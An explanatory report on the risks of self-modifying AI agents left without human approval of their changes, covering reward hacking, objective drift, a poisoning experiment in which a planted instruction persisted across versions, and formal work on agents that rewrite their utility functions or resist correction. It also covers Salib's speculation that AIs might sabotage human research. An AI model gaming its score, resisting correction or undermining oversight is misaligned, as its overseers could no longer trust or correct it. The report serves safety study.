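# Risks of self-modifying learning systems left unsupervised with large computing power

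## What these systems are and what could go wrong

A self-modifying learning system is a computer program that learns from feedback and can change the parts of itself that determine how it behaves later. These may be its code, its stored memory or its weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts). Most systems now under study are agents, meaning large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that use software tools and work through a task over many steps. Ordinary code called a harness supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory and runs its attempts at the task.

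Many programs that adapt are outside the scope of this report. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that changes through its own experience, keeps those changes after the current task, and does some exploring on its own initiative. A chatbot that becomes more formal halfway through a conversation does not qualify, because the change is lost when the conversation ends.

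If a self-modifying learning system has a great deal of computing power and nobody approves its changes, those changes could accumulate faster than anyone can audit them. The system could come to pursue something its owners never intended, and people could lose oversight of it.

### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

Here, "unsupervised" means that a system runs without a person approving each change before it takes effect. In machine learning, the word usually means learning from data without labels, as when a program sorts photographs into groups without being told which ones show cats. The makers of such a program may still test it for a year before release, while a system trained on carefully labelled data could install its own updates without anyone's approval.

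Self-modifying systems vary in how much they can change without human approval. Gao and colleagues call full autonomy "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm". EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. But Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. A system that seems to improve itself may therefore depend on human work that has been overlooked.

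### How the loop works

A hypothetical warehouse runs a program that decides which orders the staff pick each hour. The owner's objective is for every order to reach its customer by the promised date without exhausting the staff. The program cannot measure this directly, so it uses a measurable stand-in, a score equal to the share of orders marked "dispatched" by their deadline, minus a penalty for overtime.

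1. Propose a change. The program reads last week's log, finds that afternoon orders run late, and writes a rule that groups them by aisle.
2. Apply the change to a copy of the program.
3. Run the new version, in a simulated week or on the real floor.
4. Score the result.
5. Keep the change or discard it. An acceptance rule decides, for instance "keep the new version if it beats the old one over five days".
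6. Repeat, starting from a version that survived.

A system's lineage is the chain of earlier versions that led to the present one. Designers can add a gate, a check that every proposed change must pass before the acceptance rule can keep it. A gate might be a set of software tests or a manager's approval. A system is unsupervised when no person has to approve its changes.

Researchers divide this loop into different numbers of stages. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, use four: diagnose, propose, evaluate and implement. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, use seven, partly because they treat choosing the parent, the version to be modified, as a separate stage. Many systems keep an archive of versions and can modify any eligible one next, so an old version can become a parent long after newer ones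 have appeared.

Computing power determines how often the loop runs and how many candidates it tries each time. A manager who revises the schedule monthly makes twelve changes a year, but with a simulator and a large cluster, the program could try twelve overnight.

### The loop in symbols

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write one turn of the loop as

θ' = f(θ, τ, r).

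θ (theta) stands for everything about the agent that can change, which in their version means its model, memory, tools and workflow. The trajectory τ (tau) records each situation the agent met during a task and each action it took. Feedback, r, comes from the outside world or from the agent's critique of its own work. The update procedure f takes θ, τ and r and returns θ', the next version of θ. For the warehouse, θ is the current scheduler, τ is the week's log and r is the score. Repeating the update gives θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ), and the designer looks for the f that maximises the total Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ), where u is a utility that designers typically compute from performance.

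The formula does not include the owner's objective; r and u both stand in for it. Because f has no index, the formula also treats the update procedure, including the acceptance rule, as the same at every turn.

Pu and colleagues drop that assumption. They separate the policy h, which does the task, from the learning choices B, which govern how the policy learns, and from a procedure U, which revises B and can also revise itself:

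(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁),

where F is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. People commonly use "recursive self-improvement" for any loop in which each improved version makes the next improvement. Pu and colleagues are stricter and require that a revised U goes on to make later revisions. Their illustration is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested work. If it adds "run the tests first" to its own instructions, it changes h. If it changes how it selects examples for its next round of training, it changes B. If it replaces its method of devising such selection rules, it changes U. In every variant the task objective, the acceptance criteria and the resource budget stay fixed from outside.

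### What can change and what usually stays fixed

| Part | A change to it in the warehouse program | Usual practice today |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retrain the demand model on the program's own past schedules | Fixed in work on harnesses; self-training systems change them |
| Memory | Store the note "Mondays run late" and consult it later | Open to change |
| Tools | Write a new routine that groups orders by aisle | Open to change |
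| Workflow | Add a second model call that criticises each schedule | Open to change |
| Harness code | Rewrite the module that retries failed runs | Open in some systems |
| Acceptance rule | Keep a change after one good day instead of five | Usually fixed |

Ren and colleagues observe that changes outside the weights are typically faster and easier to undo, while training the weights takes more computing and alters behaviour more broadly. Whether a change counts as self-modification can also depend on what the system includes. Koch (2026) points out in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* that a model does not modify itself when an outside trainer alters its weights. If the system includes both the model and its training machinery, the same event may count as self-modification. The warehouse program counts as self-modifying because its own loop starts the retraining.

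Even ambitious systems tend to stop short of the table's last row. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system of coding agents that rewrite their own code, so that the agent could also rewrite the part of itself that writes the changes. They kept the underlying language model, the tasks and the evaluation fixed, along with the rule for choosing parent agents in the main experiments. They say this helps stability and safety, but they also describe letting the system modify those outer parts as a promising direction and report preliminary results on parent selection.

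Much of a self-modifying system's improvement comes from the parts it cannot change, such as the step that screens candidates. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports that screening improves the final agent by discarding bad candidates, but does not make the candidates themselves better. A system that can rewrite its own screening can therefore remove the step that rejects bad changes.

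### How this differs from classical self-modifying code

Programs that rewrite their own instructions are nearly as old as electronic computing. IBM's SSEC, demonstrated in January 1948, could modify its instructions as if they were data. Programmers later used self-modification to save memory. For example, a program might open a file on its first pass, then overwrite one instruction so that every later pass skipped that step. The Linux kernel still patches its own code during start-up to suit the processor it is running on.

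None of this involves learning. A programmer typically foresaw each change, and the program never compares its performance before and after, so there is no r in the notation above. Even without learning, self-modification makes software harder to analyse, and in the 1980s publishers used it to hide copy protection on floppy disks. A learning system also makes changes that no programmer wrote down in advance.

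### Three things people call a changed objective

A report that a system "changed its objective" can describe very different events, and the warehouse program can produce all of them.

A self-modifying program may change its own written objective. For example, if the file that defines the score sits in a folder the program can edit, the program could delete the overtime penalty. The acceptance rule would then read the edited file, and the next schedule would score higher than any before it. Anyone who compared the two files could see the edit, but it is harder to decide what criterion should judge it. Koch argues that if the old criterion approves the new one, the revision still rests on the old criterion, and if some further criterion approves it, that one needs examining too. Koch finds no uncontroversial example of a current artificial system that revises its own evaluation criterion.

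The learned tendencies can also shift while the file stays the same. The program retrains its model on its own best-scoring weeks, when small orders happened to wait. The model acquires a habit of putting small customers last, which persists even on quiet days when it serves no purpose, and no line of text records it. This is objective drift, a gradual or sudden shift in what the system in fact pursues. It resembles goal misgeneralisation, described in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), in which a deployed agent may pursue goals at odds with those its training objective encodes. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes how behaviour can also drift through accumulated context and shared memory, without any update to the weights. Shao and colleagues coined a broader word, misevolution, for self-improvement that departs from what people intended and does harm.

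In the remaining case, the objective stays the same but the score no longer reflects it. The warehouse software counts an order as dispatched once its label prints, so the program prints every label at eight in the morning. The on-time share jumps while the parcels sit on the dock. Raising the score without achieving the objective is called reward hacking. Let S be the score and R the true value of an outcome. The score is hackable exactly when there are two ways of behaving, A and B, with S(A) > S(B) but R(A) < R(B). Here, A is early printing and B is honest dispatch. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that score and quality tend to rise together early in training and diverge later, as optimisation reaches unfamiliar outputs where the score no longer tracks quality. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, and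 which starts to offer refunds that nobody requested.

Each case requires a different check. Comparing files reveals the deleted penalty, and a test on a quiet day reveals the neglect of small customers, but someone has to count parcels at the dock to find the labels printed too early. One case can also lead to another, since a model that trains on weeks of early label-printing may learn to do the same.

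### The chain of claims

The case for serious risk depends on five claims: the system makes many changes, people review few of them, the score used to select changes is imperfect, later versions inherit earlier errors, and the system has access to things that matter. If any one of these is false, the danger is considerably smaller. For example, a parcel scheduler that makes a thousand unreviewed changes in a simulator doesn't delay any deliveries if nobody uses its schedules.

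Published experiments have so far involved a modest number of changes. The final agents in Wang and colleagues' study came from generations 1 to 20, and Zhang and colleagues ran some of their experiments for 200 iterations. But the changes can come quickly. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the agent stored a note at 1:03 in the morning that an earlier change had over-corrected its paper-reviewing instructions, and three minutes later it stored a description of the fix. A reviewer could easily follow one such exchange, but following thousands across many runs at once would be harder. Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", though this describes what could happen and is not a measurement.

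An imperfect score can mislead even when the system doesn't cheat. Wang and colleagues compared sixteen evolved agents with their starting versions, giving each agent eight attempts at every task. Average success rose in eleven of the sixteen, but all sixteen gained some tasks and lost others that the starting version had solved at least once. One agent went from 27.4% to 32.6% on 97 banking tasks but lost ten that its starting version had solved. Some of that turnover may be luck, since a task that an agent solves once in eight tries can easily go unsolved in the next eight. But a rule that accepts new versions based only on average success would miss the real losses too. The problem is worse when the system grades its own work. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) likens a self-grading loop that counts activity as progress to reward hacking.

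Errors in a self-modifying system differ from ordinary software bugs because later versions can inherit them. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) formalizes how an update to the agent changes the agent that will write later updates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if a flawed self-test lets a bad skill into the agent's library, that skill can shape later ones. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) in which tainted benchmark tasks led an agent to write a lasting instruction to skip a check on the identity of websites. Its successors kept the instruction and produced insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. Because the experimenters planted the taint, the result shows that such an error can persist, but not how often one arises unprompted.

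Careful laboratories deliberately block these systems' access to the outside world. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ran agent-written code in isolated containers with no general connection to outside networks. A warehouse scheduler that assigns actual shifts has no such barrier, and neither does an agent with a company's passwords.

### What each kind of evidence can test

No single kind of evidence tests the whole chain. Researchers can use theory to study whether a system would have reason to edit its own objective, and whether anyone could prove a change safe before accepting it. The classic attempt is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Theory cannot show how often real systems meet its assumptions. Search experiments isolate the effect of an imperfect score by keeping the scoring method fixed, adding computing power,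 and measuring whether true quality rises along with the score.

Controlled experiments in which an agent alters itself can show errors being selected and then inherited, but the experimenters choose the tasks and usually remove real access. Audits of recorded runs test whether a reviewer with the logs can find a harmful change afterwards. Evidence about real access at full scale comes mainly from developers who run these systems in their own operations. They see things no outside laboratory can, but they choose what to publish and seldom have a comparison group. Expert judgement can cover the entire chain, including stages no system has reached, but this breadth makes it a weak test of any one link.

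Evidence also differs in how directly it bears on the question. Pu and colleagues separate findings that researchers have demonstrated in recursively self-improving systems from findings borrowed from related systems and arguments about what might happen. They find that studies of systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure have concentrated on capability gains and paid less attention to whether constraints survive and whether human intervention still works.

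## Theory: would a system change its own objective?

A system that can edit any of its own files could edit the one that defines its objective. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would normally protect its objective from change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) restates his reasoning that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue the same goal. For example, if a chess program pursues only wins, a later version that pursues pretty positions will win fewer games. The program evaluates the change by its current objective, so it rejects it.

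Omohundro's argument works only if the system judges a change by the goals it has before the change. He argued without mathematics, and later researchers have tried to work out when that condition holds. They study idealised agents that always take the action with the highest expected utility, where a utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events. Such an agent "prefers" one thing to another only in the sense that its decision rule ranks the first higher.

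### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave a formal version, first submitted in 2011. A policy is a rule that takes the history so far and picks the next action. Hibbard's policies pick two things at every step: an action a, and the policy π′ that takes over at the next step. The agent can therefore replace itself at any moment. The value of a policy π after history h is

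v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha),

where u is the utility function, ha is the history with the new action added, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes each later step count for less. The same u applies at every step, so the agent judges all its possible successors by the utility function it has now.

Hibbard proves that the best policy under this measure, π*, never replaces itself. A replacement could do strictly better only by making a better choice at some later moment, and π* by definition already makes the best available choice at every moment. Hibbard notes that this result agrees with Omohundro and with Jürgen Schmidhuber's reasoning about the Gödel machine.

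The proof assumes that the discount factor stays constant, that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent can still learn under these assumptions. It cannot use its old model of the world to judge whether a new model would predict better, so in Hibbard's framework it revises its beliefs based on what has already happened.

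### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues asked how an agent behaves when it judges the future differently. In their model, each action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the utility function or policy that will govern the next step. The agent can install almost any replacement at any time. The model overstates what real systems can do, but if this agent makes no harmful changes, an agent with fewer options won't either.

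They define three agents. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as though its present policy would go on choosing them, even after a rewrite. A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its later actions from the policy that will really be in force. At step t, the three value an action as follows:

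- Hedonistic: E_present [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ]
- Ignorant: E_present [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) ]
- Realistic: E_actual [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) ]

Each sum runs over every step k from t onwards, and hₖ is the history up to step k. E_present averages over the futures that would follow if the present policy kept acting. E_actual averages over the futures that follow when each step uses the policy that the previous step installed. The subscript on u shows whether the agent uses its present utility function (uₜ) or a later one (uₖ₊₁).

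### A chess agent with a tempting bug

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It receives a reward for winning, and its designer expects it to look for good moves. But a bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

They give no probabilities, so suppose the agent is about to play a single game, worth 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and that its best play wins 60% of the time. After the rewrite, every move has the same utility, so the agent has no reason to play well. Suppose it then wins 5% of the time.

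| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of rewriting it to 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.05 | Declines |

The hedonistic agent scores the game that follows the rewrite with the new function, which awards 1 even for a defeat. The ignorant agent uses the old function but expects its present policy to keep choosing the moves, so it calculates 0.6 either way. It is therefore indifferent to the rewrite and may rewrite itself by accident. The realistic agent works out how the rewritten agent would play, scores that play by the old function, and gets 0.05.

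Better foresight would not stop the hedonistic agent from rewriting its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that changing the function to a constant 1 gives the agent the highest value any policy can have, and they note that the same holds for a variant that correctly predicts how its own behaviour will change. This variant would foresee the games it would lose after the change, but would still score them as 1.

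For the realistic agent they prove a guarantee. If its initial policy π₁ is optimal, then every later policy πₜ that it installs satisfies

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

where Q₁ is the expected utility of an action by the original utility function. In other words, the later policy does exactly as well as the original by the original standard. The proof goes step by step. An optimal agent would lose expected utility by installing a successor that might act worse, so it installs only optimal successors, and the same reasoning then applies to them.

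The guarantee allows harmless changes. If the rewritten chess agent happened to keep playing the best moves, the realistic agent would be indifferent to the rewrite and could make it. Hibbard's result is weaker, since it shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. It also covers the ignorant agent, because rewriting ties with not rewriting at 0.6 and so is not a strict improvement. Without Hibbard's rule about ties, the ignorant agent could rewrite itself and start losing, while the realistic agent would still decline to.

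The same distinction applies to ordinary software that does no reasoning about its goals. In the warehouse, suppose the acceptance rule scores each new version using the file that version has just edited. The loop then works like the hedonistic agent, and deleting the overtime penalty raises the score. If the rule scores every version using the original file, deleting the penalty from a copy does not raise the score.

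### What the guarantee leaves out

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it and what the modification would do. They suggest replacing this assumption with a general ability to learn about such consequences, because an agent that misses the effect of a change is in the same position as the ignorant agent.

The guarantee also protects only the utility function, not the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues point out that their realistic chess agent might alter the chessboard program so that it reports a win when the agent is losing. A warehouse program could similarly leave the overtime penalty in place but falsify the overtime log.

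Most of Hibbard's paper is about this problem. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent overwrite its own observations, and argued that several kinds of agent would use it. Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the environment instead of directly from its observations. In one of his examples, the agent observes a variable that keeps its value for four steps before it may change at random, and the agent earns 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. If it keeps watching, it can predict three of every four values and must guess the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it must guess every time and averages 0.5, so it keeps watching.

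Hibbard gives two such examples but no proof for a broad class of agents. He also notes that the incentive disappears in a fully predictable environment, since an agent that has learned the pattern no longer needs to observe it.

The realistic agent protects whatever utility function it starts with, even a bad one. Everitt and colleagues warn that if designers specify the function wrongly and later try to correct it, the agent will resist. An agent meant to learn its values over time may rewrite itself to stop learning. One meant to explore may stop itself from exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility. The property that keeps such an agent's objective stable therefore makes the agent harder to correct, and people could lose oversight of it even if its objective never drifts.

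### Which imperfections grow

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined what happens to the guarantee when the agent makes mistakes, as real systems do. They calculated the most value an agent could lose from step t onwards through each of four imperfections. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so an agent can gain at most 1/(1 − γ) in total, or 10 if γ is 0.9.

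| Imperfection | Worst-case loss from step t onwards | Grows over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions that fall short of the best by up to ε | The smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | Yes, exponentially |
| Has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | No |
| Has beliefs about the environment that are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | No |
| Discounts the future too steeply | Depends only on the right and wrong discount factors | No |

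Only losses from suboptimal choice compound, because the agent discounts future losses. With a discount factor of γ, a loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a shortfall of ε can install a chain of successors that eventually loses as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent tolerates a shortfall of 0.1, or 1% of the maximum. The permitted loss grows to about 0.8 by step 21 and 6.8 by step 41, and reaches the full 10 at step 45. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. It switches from each policy in a chain to the next, acting perfectly for 44 steps and then earning nothing forever. Judged at step 1, this plan falls short of the best by slightly less than 0.1, so the agent accepts it. In their model, an agent that cannot modify itself would still be within 0.1 of the best at step 45.

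A shorter planning horizon speeds up the decline. With γ at 0.99 and the same 1% tolerance, the permitted loss reaches its maximum after about 460 steps.

The other imperfections don't compound because the agent still optimises perfectly, though with faulty information. An agent whose utility function is slightly wrong makes the same kind of mistake at every step. But it also judges its successors by that function, and any successor that departed from it would look worse, so the error persists without growing. With γ at 0.9, an agent whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 loses at most 0.2 out of 10, both at step 1 and at step 1,000. Beliefs that are wrong by 0.01 can lead to a larger loss, up to 1.65, but this limit also stays constant.

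A constant loss can still be large. In these formulas, ε is the largest error in any situation, including those the designer never considered. In the warehouse, for example, printing labels early can bring the score close to 1 while the true value is close to 0. Once ε reaches 0.5, the bound on the loss from a wrong utility function equals everything the agent could have gained. A hackable score can therefore cause the maximum loss from the first day, without any drift.

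A real system is likely to have several of these imperfections at once, and Tětek and colleagues show that if suboptimal choice is among them, the worst-case loss can again grow exponentially. They don't claim that every such agent will do this badly. Their analysis assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it, so it models the unsupervised case. An owner who values the future at the agent's discount rate loses no more than ε. The danger arises when designers add discounting to make planning manageable but care as much about step 1,000 as about step 1.

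Tětek and colleagues also make a small correction to the original theorem. They show that the equality between later and initial policies holds with probability one, rather than in every possible history as Everitt and colleagues had stated.

### Would a system decline to improve itself?

A system that protects its goals may have a reason to avoid improving itself at all. Salib (2024) makes this case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. People have reason to worry about building an AI more capable than they are, because it may pursue different goals and they don't know how to prevent that. An AI that could build a better AI would face the same problem.

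Salib, a law professor, imagines a system called AI1 that makes paper clips and considers building a more capable AI2. AI1 could copy its own objective function into AI2, but if that function gives credit only for the clips a system makes itself, the two would compete for steel. AI1 could instead give both systems a single shared function, but AI2 might still learn a different goal in training. For example, AI1 may have been rewarded for bending wire and come to pursue bending for its own sake, while AI2 might find that casting clips in moulds earns more reward and come to pursue casting. By AI1's standard, AI2 would then be a failure, however many clips it made. To prevent this, AI1 would have to find its own learned goals among billions of weights and transfer them to AI2, which Salib says nobody knows how to do.

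Salib then argues that a system would gain the relevant abilities in order of difficulty. Recognising the danger of a misaligned successor is easiest, improving an AI is harder, and ensuring that the improved version keeps the same goals is hardest. By the time a system could improve itself, it would therefore understand the risk but not yet be able to remove it. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

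In Everitt and colleagues' model the agent knows exactly which successor it is installing, whereas in Salib's argument it can't be sure the successor will keep its goal. Suppose an upgrade would raise the chess agent's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9 if the new version keeps the goal, but cut it to 0.05 otherwise. If the goal survives with probability p, the overall chance of winning after the upgrade is 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p), which exceeds 0.6 when p is above about 0.65.

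The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes the same argument and claims that an agent should not improve itself unless it can guarantee that its successor will share its goals. But in this example the agent needs only about two-to-one odds that its successor will share them. Salib concludes more cautiously that self-improvement is less likely than people usually assume.

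*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page in the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. It argues that an AI can probably achieve more of whatever it wants by becoming smarter. It also suggests that AIs may eventually understand and edit their own weights, or design a successor that is easier to understand. Either would raise p and make an upgrade more appealing.

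Some improvements, such as running on faster chips or making exact copies of itself, also carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, though he thinks a much faster system might still develop different priorities. He is less sure about copies, since two systems that each pursue "metal bent by me" are competitors. Other readers objected that a system which edits its own code has no separate successor to worry about. Salib replied on the Alignment Forum, as petersalib, that the edited system might still have different goals and would then want to keep them.

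Competition could also change the calculation, because a chess agent with an improving rival can't count on winning 60% of its games by staying as it is. If its chance of winning without the upgrade would fall to 30%, it should accept the upgrade once p is above about 0.29. Salib acknowledges that arms races may explain why people keep building AI that they consider dangerous. He thinks AIs might cooperate more easily, because they could show each other their code and there would be very few of them at first. They might even sabotage human research to stop more capable systems from appearing. He supports this with early work in game theory, not with observations of such systems.

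The argument also leaves out many systems that people are building now. Salib excludes tools that people use to improve AI but that have no model of their own goals, and he calls them a serious danger that deserves close scrutiny. The warehouse program is one of these tools. It doesn't check whether next week's version will share its goals, so a difference in goals would not make it stop.

### Trained networks may not maximise anything fixed

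The theorems of Hibbard, Everitt and Tětek all concern agents that choose actions by a utility function, and training may not produce such an agent. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the available keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. The reward had always been for opening chests, but the AI had learned to pursue keys as well. Salib adds that the goals a network learns will probably look less tidy to people than "collect keys".

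The theorems apply only to a system that uses its utility function to compare possible successors. It is not enough for the system's behaviour to maximise some utility function, because in a narrow sense any behaviour does. For an agent that cannot modify itself, Everitt and colleagues construct such a function by assigning a utility of 1 whenever the agent does what its policy dictates and 0 otherwise, which makes every policy optimal. A function built this way fits a network with steady goals and a network with shifting habits equally well, so it can't help predict which of them will protect its objective.

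In ordinary training, the network makes no such comparison. An outside procedure adjusts the weights to raise the score, regardless of what the network was pursuing before. Everitt and colleagues don't count standard learning algorithms as self-modifying, because the algorithm follows one overall policy even as the behaviour it produces changes. When the warehouse program retrains its model and the model learns to put small customers last, the theorem doesn't cover the resulting drift in its objective.

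Everitt and colleagues defend the idealisation by suggesting that systems may approach perfect rationality as they become more intelligent. If so, more capable systems should protect their goals more reliably. But Tětek and colleagues show that an agent very close to perfect can still, in the worst case, lose everything after enough steps. The theorems describe what an ideal agent would do and how badly a nearly ideal one could go wrong, but not how quickly a trained network's objective will drift, which researchers have to measure in real agents.

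## Theory: can a change be proved safe before it is accepted?

An agent that judges every change by its present utility function can still make a bad change if it mispredicts the effects. A real system can test a change first, but tests cover only the situations that arise during testing. A mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow, so researchers have asked whether a self-modifying system, or a separate gate, could prove each change safe before accepting it.

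### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a proof searcher, which starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, what is known about the environment, and the utility function.

1. The searcher writes a candidate program that would replace some or all of the machine's code.
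2. It builds a proof about that candidate. Its instructions let it add only axioms, valid inferences and direct readings of the machine's own memory, so no faulty step can enter.
3. It checks whether the last line of the proof has the form u(switch to the candidate at time t) > u(keep the present code at time t).
4. If so, the machine runs the candidate, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

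In the standard version, u is the machine's expected total reward from then until the end of its lifetime, taking into account the resources that computing uses.

If the program keeps its present code, it also keeps searching for something better. Suppose a patch would raise the warehouse program's remaining reward from 100 to 110 but would delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would otherwise soon find a rewrite that raises the reward to 130, keeping the present code yields about 130, so no correct proof can show that the patch is better. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality. The comparison also covers all later rewrites, because u includes all future reward.

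The machine can change its utility function only if it proves that the change is useful according to its current one. It therefore evaluates rewrites the same way the realistic chess agent does, and would not install a utility function that always returns 1.

A proof can rule out mistakes about how a change will affect the formal utility function, but the function itself may be wrong. If the warehouse's axioms award a point for every label printed before the deadline, the machine could prove that printing all the labels at eight in the morning raises its utility. The proof would be valid, and the machine would adopt the rule.

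### Why no full version exists

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, partly because searching for proofs can take so much computation. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries many short programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the running time equal to its assumed probability. A program that takes 100 yes-or-no choices to specify might have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the searcher could need about 10³⁰ steps for every step that program takes. This factor stays constant as problems get harder, which is why Schmidhuber calls the method optimal in its order of complexity. The machine could speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the speed-up is worthwhile.

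Another difficulty is that a proof depends on its axioms, and a mistake in them could make its conclusion false. Schmidhuber points out that the axioms can describe an uncertain world, and that a proof only has to establish which option is better, without calculating exact utilities. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time needed to install the new version. But a theorem about a new warehouse schedule would need axioms about customers, staff and lorries. For a language model, the theorem would have to connect changes in millions or billions of weights to the model's later behaviour.

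Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and argues that people face the same limits of provability. But people adopt unproven improvements after testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes this approach, replacing proof with tests on coding tasks.

### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A related result makes it hard for a machine that relies on proofs to trust its successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents". *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the tiling problem, in which an agent tries to make sure it can trust its future selves to help with its goals.

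The obstacle arises in these steps.

1. An agent acts only when its proof system shows that the action serves its goal.
2. It considers switching on a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system.
3. The successor will face situations the agent can't foresee, so the agent can't check its actions one by one. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.
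4. Because both use the same system, the agent must prove its own system trustworthy. For every statement X, it must prove "if the system proves X, then X is true".
5. Löb's theorem makes this impossible for a consistent system. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, a system that proves Prov(X) → X also proves X, where Prov(X) means "the system proves X".
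6. Let X be "0 = 1". A system that could prove the general guarantee would also prove that 0 = 1. From there it could prove anything, including that every rewrite is safe.

Löb's theorem may seem surprising, because "if I can prove it, it is true" sounds harmless. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, "if the system proves L, then X". If the system proved L, it could also prove that it had done so, and X would follow. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if L is provable, X is provable. Suppose it has also proved Prov(X) → X. Together, these give "if L is provable, then X", which is L. The system has therefore proved L, and so it proves X.

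*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the assumptions behind this argument. The reasoner accepts whatever follows from what it accepts, accepts that it accepts these things, and accepts every theorem of its logic. Standard logics of knowledge and belief make all these assumptions, and these logics become inconsistent once the reasoner can form sentences like L. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

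An agent can sometimes prove that a weaker proof system is sound, and therefore trust a successor that uses it. But if every generation is weaker than the last, a long lineage runs out of reasoning power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless chain of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of strength. It also suggests restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic reasoning as a partial way around the obstacle, and accepts only approximate trust over a limited period.

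The obstacle rules out blanket trust in a successor of equal strength, but a machine could still prove many narrower claims, such as that a new sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one in less time. Present-day agents change themselves without proofs, so they avoid the obstacle but also lack the protection a proof would give.

### Rice's theorem and the universal checker

A separate gate could check the changes, so that the system would not have to verify its own changes. Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits what such a gate can do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no checker can always finish with the right answer about whether a program behaves that way. A checker can count the lines in the warehouse scheduler, because that depends only on the program's text, but no checker can decide for every possible scheduler whether it will ever give someone a sixteen-hour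 shift.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this limit to self-modification. Their gate is a program V that takes the current agent p and a candidate q, and always finishes with "accept" or "reject". They prove that no gate can be both sound, meaning it accepts only real improvements, and complete, meaning it accepts all of them.

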